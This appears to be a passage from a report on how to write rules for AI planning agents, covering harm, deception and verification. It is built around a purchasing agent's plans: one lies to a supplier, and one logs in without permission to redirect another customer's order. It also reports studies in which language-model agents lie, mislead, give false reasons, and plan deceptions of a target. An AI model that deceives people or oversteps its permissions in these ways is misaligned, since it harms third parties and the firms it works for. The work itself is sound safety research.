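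To compare plans, a designer lists the goals that other agents might have and gives each a weight, which can represent how likely or how important the goal is. The score of a plan is

Σ w(g, i) × [agent i can no longer reach goal g]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

A compiler can build this score into an ordinary planning problem with action costs. The planner first reaches the original goal, and a special action then saves a copy of the resulting state. From there, the planner tries to reach each goal on the list using only the actions of the agent concerned, returning to the saved state before each new goal. Marking a goal as done adds nothing to the plan's cost if the planner reached it, and adds the goal's weight otherwise. Every goal must be marked, so the lowest-cost solution begins with a plan that blocks the lowest total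 weight of other agents' goals. In the simpler version for fluents, marking a fluent adds 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it has changed.

Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on the truck problem and nine problems adapted from standard planning domains, with all weights equal to 1. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

| What the planner minimised | Fluents changed | Other agents' policies broken, out of 52 | Other agents' goals blocked, out of 27 |
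|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken policies | Not reported | 11 | Not reported |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | Not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed fluents did little to help the other agents. In one problem, it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Directly minimising interference with the other agents' policies or goals worked far better, although Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the choice of problems.

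By the same figures, a hard constraint against blocking any listed goal would have left the planner with a plan in nine of the ten problems, all except the truck's. A hard constraint against breaking any listed policy would have left it with a plan in only five. Other agents' existing plans are much easier to disrupt than their goals, so a filter that protects those plans will often have to reject every available plan.

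Minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds on each problem, plus up to 17 seconds for compilation, while ordinary planning took half a second or less. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in one problem by adding useless copies, compilation went from about one second to about 50. The method also assumes that other agents act only after the plan has finished, and it accounts for only the next goal that one of them might pursue.

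Adding up weights also means that many small harms can outweigh a large one. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks values in levels instead. Each value is a temporal-logic formula, and the planner compares two plans on the top level first, moving down only to break ties. The paper defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies all the values. Without a ranking, a robot that had to choose between killing a human and leaving a door open would have no reason to prefer either, since each option violates one value. The agent's own goal is also ranked, and Grandi and colleagues suggest limiting how high it can rank so that it never overrides safety.

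### When someone else would have done the damage

Do-no-harm permits a harmful plan if the same harm would have happened anyway, a weakness that the trolley cases do not reveal. Suppose the purchasing agent carries out plan C on Wednesday, and a rival firm's agent would have taken the other customer's order on Thursday if it were still in the warehouse. When the test replays the plan without the redirection, the rival takes the parts instead. The customer ends up with nothing whichever actions the agent skips, so plan C passes.

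Philosophers call this pre-emption. It is a standard objection to the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, express this account as a formula. When there is no uncertainty, the harm that an action a does to a person, compared with a default action ā, is

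h = max{0, U(what would have happened under ā) − U(what did happen)}

Here U is the person's own utility. When the outcome is uncertain, they take an average over what might have happened.

The main example from Richens and colleagues shows why a rule against harm can't be based only on outcomes. Half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but the first has an expected harm of zero and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent maximizing any objective that scores only actions and outcomes will choose a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment. Reliably avoiding harm therefore requires a causal model. A symbolic planner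 already has one in its action descriptions, if they are correct.

The formula alone does not solve pre-emption. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives zero harm. They solve this by changing only Alice's action and holding Eve's at what it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob keeps his clubs, which means Alice has harmed him. The same method shows that plan C harms the customer, because if the redirection is removed and the rival still takes nothing, the customer has its parts.

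But the method can condemn an act of mercy. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots Bob to spare him. If we hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, Alice has harmed Bob, because Eve did not in fact torture him. Richens and colleagues compare this with a case that has the same causal structure, in which Alice steals $1 and thereby prevents Eve from stealing $2. There, Alice does seem to have harmed the person she stole from. They conclude that direct harm and total harm are separate questions, and that someone has to choose which one to ask.

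Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to cover all such cases with one definition. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse for her than a default level of utility, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation changes the action and may hold any other facts at their actual values. Under this test, a military drone that bombs a refugee camp does harm even if rebels were about to destroy the camp anyway. They also define strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out even worse.

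Richens and colleagues reply that holding facts fixed in this way lets the definition count harm where there is none. They imagine an officer watching a soldier drown. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, even though nothing the officer chose could have saved him.

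A filter designer must therefore choose between two kinds of error. The simple counterfactual test wrongly accepts plan C whenever another thief is waiting. The broader causal test rejects plan C, but it also rejects some harmless plans and can even rule out doing nothing, which may leave the agent with no permitted option. The causal test is also slow in the worst case. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an action did harm is at least as hard as deciding causation, which is believed to be harder than problems in NP or co-NP. They expect this to matter little in practice because the relevant models will be small, but a planner's world model may contain hundreds of fluents.

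### What people still have to decide

The definitions compare a plan with different baselines, so the same plan can count as harmful under one and harmless under another. Suppose the firm has bought parts from the same small supplier every month for ten years, and this month its agent buys elsewhere. Compared with the start state, the plan does no harm, because the old supplier has no less money than before. The plan also passes do-no-harm, because skipping the new purchase would not bring the old supplier an order. But if the designer marks "the old supplier has no order this month" as bad, the plan fails the Asimovian test, because the agent could have ordered from that supplier.

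Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, whether the supplier is harmed depends on what the supplier was entitled to expect. They compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects it. The actions and effects are identical, but they think it reasonable to find harm only in the American case. They offer no general method for choosing the default against which harm is judged, and regard this flexibility as an advantage because it makes disagreement about the default explicit. With a filter, someone has to settle that disagreement before the planner runs.

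The answer can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer's model has only two options, the fence or the collision, so under that model the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

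People must also decide whose losses count. *Owner-Harm* (2026) says an agent causes owner-harm if its actions leave the owner worse off than at the start. The owner is whoever deploys the agent and answers for its actions. If the owner's utility counted only money, honest plan A would cause owner-harm because it costs the firm $5,000, while plan C would not, at least until someone noticed the theft. A rule to protect third parties must use the customer's utility instead. The method that Klassen and colleagues propose protects only the agents and goals on its list, and they warn that a robot preserving those goals might disrupt others even more.

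Finally, someone has to specify which facts are bad. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by AI agents, gives a broad list of harms, including loss of privacy, money, health and reputation. Its financial category covers any direct or indirect monetary loss. By that standard, plan B harms the supplier, because the false quote costs it $400. But an honest request for a discount that saved the firm $400 would cost the supplier the same amount. A rule that blocked plan B because of the supplier's loss would therefore also block ordinary bargaining.

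## How can "do not deceive" be written as a rule?

Plan B is wrong because of the lie, since an honest request could cost the supplier the same $400. A rule against lying is harder to write than a rule against logging in to someone's system, because the same words can be honest one month and a lie the next. Whether an agent deceives someone depends on what the agent believes, what the other person comes to believe, and what the agent is trying to achieve, none of which appear in a list of actions.

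The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for the traditional definition of lying. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A planner can check the first two without knowing anything about the listener, so the simplest filter uses only those.

### A rule about assertions

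Suppose the planner represents each message as an action assert(p, x), meaning "tell x that p". The rule "never assert what the world model says is false" then becomes a precondition:

assert(p, x) requires that p is true in the current state

In classical planning, any fact missing from the state counts as false. No rival has offered less, so the planner cannot use plan B. If a rival offers $45 next month, the fact becomes true and the agent may mention the offer. The check takes one lookup per message, so it is fast enough to run during the search. If the world model has no fluent for past prices, the rule also blocks an invented price history, because nothing in the state supports it.

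The rule compares a message with the agent's world model, so an agent with an outdated price list can say something false by mistake, without lying, and still pass. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from lies in the same way: a language model that cites a nonexistent reference it judges to be real has made an error but reported its judgment faithfully.

Promises need a different check, because the current state is not enough to tell whether "we will pay within ten days" is true. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what language-model agents in a strategy game said they would do next with what they then did. Even when the agents had no permission to lie, 44% of these statements were dishonest. A planner can make the same comparison before acting and reject any plan that contains the promise but not the payment.

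### Misleading without a false statement

The purchasing agent can get the same discount in other ways:

| Version of plan B | What the agent does | Assertion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Says falsely that a rival has offered less | Blocks it |
| True statement | Says that it has asked two rivals for quotes, omitting that both were higher | Lets it through |
| Silence | Accepts when the supplier, misled by a rumour, offers to match a cheaper quote | Lets it through |
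| Broker | Instructs a broker to mention a cheaper offer | Lets it through |
| Gossip | Tells a haulage firm about a cheaper offer, expecting the supplier to hear of it | Blocks it if the rule covers every listener |

Under the traditional definition, only the original is a lie to the supplier. In the encyclopedia's example of a misleading truth, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

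A designer can cover the broker case by treating an instruction to say p as an assertion of p. The true statement and the silence are harder to cover, and they may matter most. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that a game character built to deceive used misdirection in 95.8% of its successful deceptions and fabrication in the rest. Checking its statements for falsehoods would have missed nearly all of these deceptions. Its targets were other language-model agents, so the figure may not apply to people.

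### A definition based on belief and intention

In 2023, Ward and co-authors proposed a definition that does not depend on the wording of a message. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and build a filter from it. The definition applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and agents' decisions affect one another and each agent's utility. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

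1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if it would be willing to choose another policy, provided the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent's best reply is to attack only after a retreat.

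A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller does not share this belief. Defending earns the signaller 2 points, while an honest retreat would have led to an attack and earned only 1. The signaller defends in order to prevent the attack, because if the opponent were certain to hold back, it would prefer to retreat and get 3 points.

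In a second game, the signaller sees a number and sends a report to a player who bets on it. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller on both games in three ways:

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceives | Deceives |
| Remove the signaller's influence on the other player during training | Learns the best honest policy | Learns nothing useful |
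| Test each improved policy for deception and reject it if it fails | Learns the best honest policy | Learns the best honest policy |

Removing all influence fails in the betting game because the signaller can score only by informing the other player. The last method, called shielding, is a plan filter applied to whole policies. It tests every possible setting of the game, so the check is exact, but the games have only a handful of settings and last a single step. A game with 30 unknown yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion settings to test. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from and assumes that the other player's policy never changes.

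In the purchasing example, φ is "a rival has offered less" and the supplier's decision is whether to give the discount. If the supplier gives the discount only because it believes φ, every version in the earlier table counts as deception.

Applied literally, however, the definition can also classify an honest agent as deceptive. Suppose the supplier already believes the rumour, and the agent, unaware of this, asks for a discount. The supplier grants the discount because of a false belief, the agent asked in order to get it, and the agent does not share the belief. All three conditions hold, because the first covers the supplier's decision regardless of where the false belief came from.

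The definition can also miss a lie. If the supplier does not believe the false quote, the second condition fails, so a planner that wrongly models the supplier as sceptical would allow the lie. The traditional definition of lying does not require anyone to believe the lie, and the assertion rule blocks it whatever the supplier thinks.

### Testing for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) work out the test of intention in detail in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In its simplest form, an agent intended an outcome if something else it could have done would have served it equally well, had that alternative also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were guaranteed, but would still start the fire if only the car's destruction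 were guaranteed. So he intended to get the money, but not to destroy the car.

A symbolic planner can run this test on its own plans. If it scores plans by money saved, plan B scores 400 and plan A scores 0. If it then adds a guaranteed discount to plan A, both score 400, so the lie in plan B was a means to the discount.

If the world model has a fluent for the supplier's belief, the planner can apply the same test to the belief itself, which would correct the verdict on the polite request. Even if the supplier were certain to believe the rumour, the agent would still have to ask for a discount to gain anything, so it did not ask in order to create the belief. The silent agent fails this test, because if the supplier were certain to go on believing the rumour anyway, the agent would lose nothing by correcting the supplier instead of staying silent.

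The full definition is more complicated because an agent can have several reasons, none sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good and get a tax deduction, but wouldn't donate for any one of these alone. The test is therefore to find a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every such set is infeasible in practice.

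The test also doesn't count a false belief as deception if it is only a side effect of the agent's plan, even a foreseen one. If the agent sends every supplier a standard form, knowing that one of them will misread it, and gains nothing from the misreading, it has not deceived that supplier. A designer who wants to prevent such misunderstandings has to forbid the agent from causing false beliefs it foresees, as well as those it intends.

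An observer who cannot read an agent's scores can instead guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural version agrees with the original for an agent that responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain.

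Language models do not reliably meet that condition. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Either version of the test depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so a checker cannot determine what the agent intended from a single trace.

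The survey *AI Deception* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving intention out of its definition. Behaviour is deceptive under this definition if it leads someone to a false belief and to actions that benefit the AI system. The definition is easier to apply, but it may count an agent that profits from an honest misunderstanding as a deceiver.

### Modelling the listener

Programs that plan deceptions show how much a belief-based filter has to represent. *Strategic Deception in Agents*, a 2004 master's thesis by Christian, describes a planner that gets someone else to carry out its goals unknowingly. The planner starts with a model of the target's goals, abilities and beliefs, and simulates the target's planning. It looks for a plan that would achieve both the target's goals and its own, then chooses true and false statements that would lead the target to adopt that plan.

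Suppose the purchasing agent wants the other customer to give up its 100 parts. The customer could do this by cancelling its order and buying elsewhere, but it has a better plan, which is to wait for delivery. Christian's planner looks for competing plans like this and defeats each one by undermining a belief it relies on, for example by telling the customer that the order will not ship for three weeks. The planner must also predict what the customer will observe and when, to make sure the customer does not discover the lie too early.

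A filter would need much of the same model to detect that a remark about shipping will make the customer cancel. A planner given that model would also have most of what it needs to deceive if the filter were ever missing or wrong.

Other work on deceptive planning concerns hiding a goal from an observer. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, call an action truthful if it could be the first step of a cheapest plan from the current state to the real goal, and deceptive otherwise. They then measure a whole plan π, where π* is a cheapest plan from the start:

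- deceptive quantity = deceptive actions ÷ all actions
- deception cost = (cost of π − cost of π*) ÷ cost of π
- deception score = deceptive quantity ÷ deception cost

In one example, a robot has to collect keys to reach its goal. Each action costs 1.

| Plan | Cost | Deceptive actions | Quantity | Deception cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the real goal | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
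| Go to a similar false goal first | 48 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| First collect the keys that both goals need | 30 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Price and colleagues also tested how often their plans misled two programs that infer an agent's goal from its actions. On delivery problems, one program failed to rank the real goal first during 44% of the lowest-cost plan, and the other during 40%. When the agent visited a similar false goal first, both figures rose to about 90%, and the average plan cost rose from 13.7 to 22.3.

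These measures would make a poor filter by themselves. A rule that the deceptive quantity must be zero would forbid every detour, including one a robot takes to avoid a spill. A quantity of zero also does not mean that an observer will guess the goal correctly, and different observers can draw different conclusions from the same plan. In the grid problems, one program failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of the optimal plan and the other for 31%, although that plan contains no deceptive actions.

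Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure the listener's beliefs directly. Their score, belief misalignment, is

(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) ÷ n

Here φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, n is the number of messages from the speaker, and ‖ ‖ adds up the errors over all the facts. Suppose the supplier starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a cheaper rival, and assumes that anything it hears is true with probability 0.95. After the false quote, its belief rises to

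(0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

The truth is 0, so the error has grown from 0.2 to 0.83 and the score is 0.63.

This simple listener updates only on facts the speaker states, so the remark about asking two rivals for quotes would score zero. In their experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues instead asked a language model what the listener would now believe, a method that can pick up hints. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, against 0.609 with a count of false statements. The measure still gives zero to an agent that stays silent and leaves the listener's existing mistake uncorrected, because the listener's error has not grown.

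### How broad should the rule be?

A designer with belief fluents could try to rule out misleading true statements with one of Weld and Etzioni's rules, dont-disturb("if the supplier believes p, then p is true"). This rules out the false quote and, if the model includes the supplier's inference, the misleading true statement. But if the supplier rightly believes that no rival has offered less, and the agent then asks around and gets a cheaper quote, the agent has made that belief false. The rule would therefore forbid the agent to ask unless it told the supplier the result. The same problem arises with almost any private action, because it leaves somebody with an outdated belief.

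Surprise parties have the same problem. An assertion rule forbids telling the guest of honour that the evening will be a quiet dinner, but allows the organiser to say nothing about the 30 people coming. Ward's definition can count the silence as deception too, because the organiser keeps quiet so that the guest will arrive suspecting nothing.

The assertion rule also forbids some tactful statements. It blocks the white lie that a dress looks good, which the traditional definition also counts as a lie. It also blocks a servant from saying "Madam is not at home", although the visitor may understand this to mean that she does not want company. A designer can fix the second case by giving the phrase its conventional meaning in the world model, but would have to do so for each such phrase.

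Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty for agents at work. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divide up tasks for their users. Two employees had privately told colleagues that they would not work with Bob because of harassment, but one of the two had to work with him. Another agent kept asking for "the actual obstacle". Of the 135 agents that used open-weight models and tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but irrelevant one as the real reason. Strong confidentiality instructions cut the share that revealed the secret from 71% to 1%.

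Under an assertion rule, an agent can keep this secret by declining to explain. A rule requiring it to correct every false belief would make it reveal the harassment as soon as a colleague guessed wrongly. But if the agent declines to explain, the team may not agree on who does what. The agent can also give in and accept the task with Bob, which Taraz and colleagues list as another response that is honest, keeps the secret and lets the work go ahead.

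There are good reasons to keep the hard constraint narrow. An assertion rule gives the same result whoever is listening, and applying it doesn't require modeling the listener or testing for intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds beliefs so hard to attribute to language models that looking for something other than deception itself may be more fruitful.

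A narrow rule also lets a designer handle misleading truths separately. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses one test for false statements, which ignores omissions and refusals, and another for misdirection, which checks whether the agent presented an innocent explanation as the main one. A designer could make the ban on false statements absolute and send suspected misdirection to a person for review. For familiar tricks, a specific duty may be enough. For example, if the purchasing agent may mention other quotes only when it also states the lowest price, it can no longer mislead with the remark about two rivals.

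A narrower rule seems the better design for most agents, because users will want to switch off a broad one that blocks ordinary discretion. But the narrower rule will still accept some deceptive plans, and a capable planner will look for them.

Even a narrow rule is harder to apply to ordinary prose than to assert(p, x). *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instructs a checker to list every factual claim an agent makes to a customer and compare each with the company's policy. An invented fee or technical obstacle counts as false even if the agent words it politely or makes true statements elsewhere. That works for "there is a $20 restocking fee". It is less clear how the checker should treat "you may want to look at your price again", which states no fact about rivals but may well make the supplier think of a rival.

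## How are the rules checked, and what does a proof establish?

A firm's policy document states its rules in sentences such as "never use another company's systems without permission". Somebody has to translate each sentence into a formula before a planner can use it, and if the formula is wrong, every later check tests the wrong rule.

### Translating a sentence into a formula

Language models are the obvious translators, because they read English and can write PDDL. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies and call this translation the bottleneck of the approach. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations preserved the original meaning.

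Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). Models received an English description of a planning problem and a file listing the available actions and predicates (types of fact), and had to write down the objects, the start state and the goal. A program graded each answer by turning it and the correct version into graphs, adding any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and testing whether the graphs matched, ignoring object names.

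Of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct translations. A planner's success is therefore little evidence that the translation was correct. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on examples. Some of the failures were errors of form, since models often added object types that the domain did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the grader ignored types.

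Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested three models on about 60 Planetarium problems each. A model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a second language model acting as critic.

| Model | Meaning kept, no worked example | Meaning kept, one worked example |
|---|---|---|
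| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The survey's figure is therefore out of date for strong models on this benchmark. But the benchmark is easy in some respects, because it covers only three classical domains and supplies the domain description ready-made, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out. When Rosa and colleagues moved to problems with numbers and durations, translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference version only 7% to 25% of the time. A mismatch does not prove that a translation is wrong, so the true accuracy is unknown, which matters to a firm whose rules mention prices and deadlines.

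The goals people write are also less tidy than those in benchmarks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals from staff at their company, most written by people who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates, and the right answer was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of those 45 goals. With a safety rule, this is the more dangerous mistake, because the planner then enforces a different rule and nobody gets an error message.

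All these tests concern start states and goals. For rules in temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks. Even a much lower error rate would matter for a long policy. If a translator gets each rule right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all the rules right in a 50-rule policy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

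### Checking the translation

The manager who wrote the policy may be unable to read temporal logic but can still judge a plan. Suppose the policy says "do not open another customer's order without permission". That could mean permission from the supplier, who runs the system, or from the customer, and a translator may pick either. A program can search for a plan that one candidate formula allows and the other forbids. Here, it finds one in which the supplier agrees, nobody asks the customer, and the agent opens the order. The manager only has to say whether that plan is acceptable.

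Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, a tool that asks the user about ambiguous requirements. It reduces errors, but some remain when a requirement is new or unclear. Replacing the user with another language model looks risky. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from their critic, GPT-4.1-mini, by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

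A translator can also leave something out. To catch omissions, a designer can split the policy into clauses and list, for each one, the formal rule, a plan it must reject and a plan it must accept:

| Clause | Formal rule | Must reject | Must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in only with permission | (¬login U permission) ∨ G ¬login | Log in, then ask | Ask, receive permission, log in |
| Do not redirect other customers' orders | G ¬redirected | Get permission, log in, redirect an order | Get permission, log in, check stock |
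| Log out when finished | ¬login in the final state | Log in, order, stop | Log in, order, log out |

An empty cell in the second column means the translator skipped a clause. The example plans help detect rules that are present but never reject anything. If no action in the world model makes "redirected" true, the second rule accepts every plan, including the example it was supposed to reject.

Full coverage shows only that each clause has a rule and that each rule handles its examples correctly. The examples include only cases their author thought of, so it helps to have a program search for bad plans as well.

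### Searching for a plan that breaks the rule

A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and either returns a sequence of actions that breaks a rule, called a counterexample, or reports that there is none. When it is applied to a planner's world model, it can return counterexamples that no planner would choose. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) gives the example of a microwave oven that goes into an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A model checker searching for a way to reach that state returns the single action "start oven". A planner with the goal of heating food would never return that plan, because it heats nothing, and would close the door before starting the oven.

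In the purchasing example, an ordinary model checker would return the one-step sequence "log in", which breaks the permission rule but obtains no parts. A designer might respond by deleting the login action, but that would also remove plans that log in with the supplier's permission.

Shrinah and Eder instead ask for a sequence that both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. Let p be the condition that must always be true, let g be the goal, and let "F a" mean that a is true now or at some later point. The model checker tests

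p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

Any counterexample to p′ is a plan in which p is false at some point and the goal g is true at some point. The model is also changed so that no action is possible once g is true. Otherwise, the checker could return a harmless plan with a violation added after the goal, even though a planner would have stopped there.

For the permission rule, p can be "the automaton is not in its broken position". The checker now returns plan C, in which the agent logs in without permission and redirects the other customer's order. If the checker had returned nothing, no plan it covers for this goal and start state would break the rule in the model.

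A designer can test the rule itself with a similar query, asking the checker for a plan that reaches the goal, obeys the rule and leaves the other customer without parts. With only the permission rule, the checker returns a plan to get the supplier's permission, log in and redirect the order. The designer can then easily see that the rule is missing its second clause, even without having drawn up the table.

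This method is narrower than an ordinary check because it covers only one start state and one goal. A firm that gives its agent a new task every day has to repeat it every day. Shrinah and Eder also count a plan as a valid counterexample only if it has no unnecessary steps. Suppose the planner returns plan A with a needless login added, and the longer plan breaks the rule. Their definition excludes the longer plan because plan A alone would have reached the goal. They therefore limit the method to planners that never return redundant plans. A language model that writes out a plan isn't guaranteed to avoid redundant steps.

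The number of states can also be a problem, since it doubles with each yes-or-no fact added to the model. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks may need hundreds.

### A guarantee that holds for any planner

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove a property of the program that carries out the plan instead of searching the states. They consider a rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model proposes the actions, and a separate program, the executor, decides whether to run them.

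An action is irreversible in the model if no sequence of the rover's reversible actions can restore the earlier state. The rover has two such actions. It can remove a module from a unit that is powered on, which ruins the connector and requires approval from Earth, and it can hand over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks in place.

The executor marks each fact about the base as true, false or unknown. It begins with a small set of trusted facts, such as surveyed locations, and afterwards only measurements can change a mark. The inventory record and the language model's own statements never do. The executor then applies a different test to each type of action:

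- It runs a reversible action unless it knows that some precondition is false.
- It runs an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true.

If the inventory record lists a spare part in a certain slot, the rover may reach for it without checking, because an empty slot would only waste time. But if the language model proposes handing over cargo and the executor has not determined whether the destination is free, the executor first schedules the quickest set of measurements that would determine this. If no measurement can do so in time, the rover stops and reports which action it could not safely take.

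The theorem is that every irreversible action starts in a state where all its preconditions are actually true, whatever planner is used and however wrong the inventory record is. It depends on these assumptions:

- The trusted starting facts are true.
- An action changes only the facts listed among its effects, although it may fail to produce some of them. Measuring changes nothing.
- A listed set of facts, such as whether a breaker has tripped, can change without the rover's doing anything. The rover reads all of them just before each action, and none changes between the reading and the action.
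- Every conclusive measurement is correct. A measurement may also be inconclusive.

The proof shows by induction that every fact the executor has marked true or false is marked correctly. The marks are correct at the start because the trusted facts are true. Suppose they are correct before some step. If the step is a measurement, the proof assumes the new marks are correct. If it is an action, the executor checks each listed effect. A conclusive check gives a correct mark, and an inconclusive one resets the fact to unknown, which cannot be wrong. All other facts stay the same, except those that change by themselves, which the rover reads again before acting. The marks are therefore still correct after the step. The executor starts an irreversible action only when it has marked every precondition true, so every precondition is true when the action starts.

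The argument doesn't depend on the language model, so the theorem still holds if that model is replaced with a worse or even a malicious one. It also holds for any number of states. The base has at least 355 yes-or-no facts, which give far too many states to enumerate, but the induction doesn't require enumerating them.

Huang and colleagues tested the executor only in simulation. In 21,000 simplified trials with perfect sensors, it never ran an irreversible action on a false precondition, even when every inventory entry was false or when the researchers had tampered with every plan containing an irreversible action. A rival executor that ran any action unless its preconditions were known to be false made this mistake in about 7% of trials.

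They also ran a detailed physical simulation with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner. Over 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unknown precondition 19 times during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. The rival executor ran all 21 proposals it received, and eight had a false precondition, including six attempts to put cargo on an occupied stand.

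Despite this caution, the rover completed 20 of 21 runs involving faults or obstacles that the standard procedures did not cover. Hand-written procedures of the type used in space missions completed none of these runs until engineers revised them. When the executor withheld a cargo handover, the check usually took 5.7 seconds.

Real sensors make mistakes, so the researchers also tested what happens when the last assumption fails. With up to 2% of readings wrong, they saw no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials. With 5% wrong, they saw two in 1,000 trials, and with 10% wrong, four. A wrong reading does damage only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. The simulated rover's own sensors were wrong 0.72% of the time.

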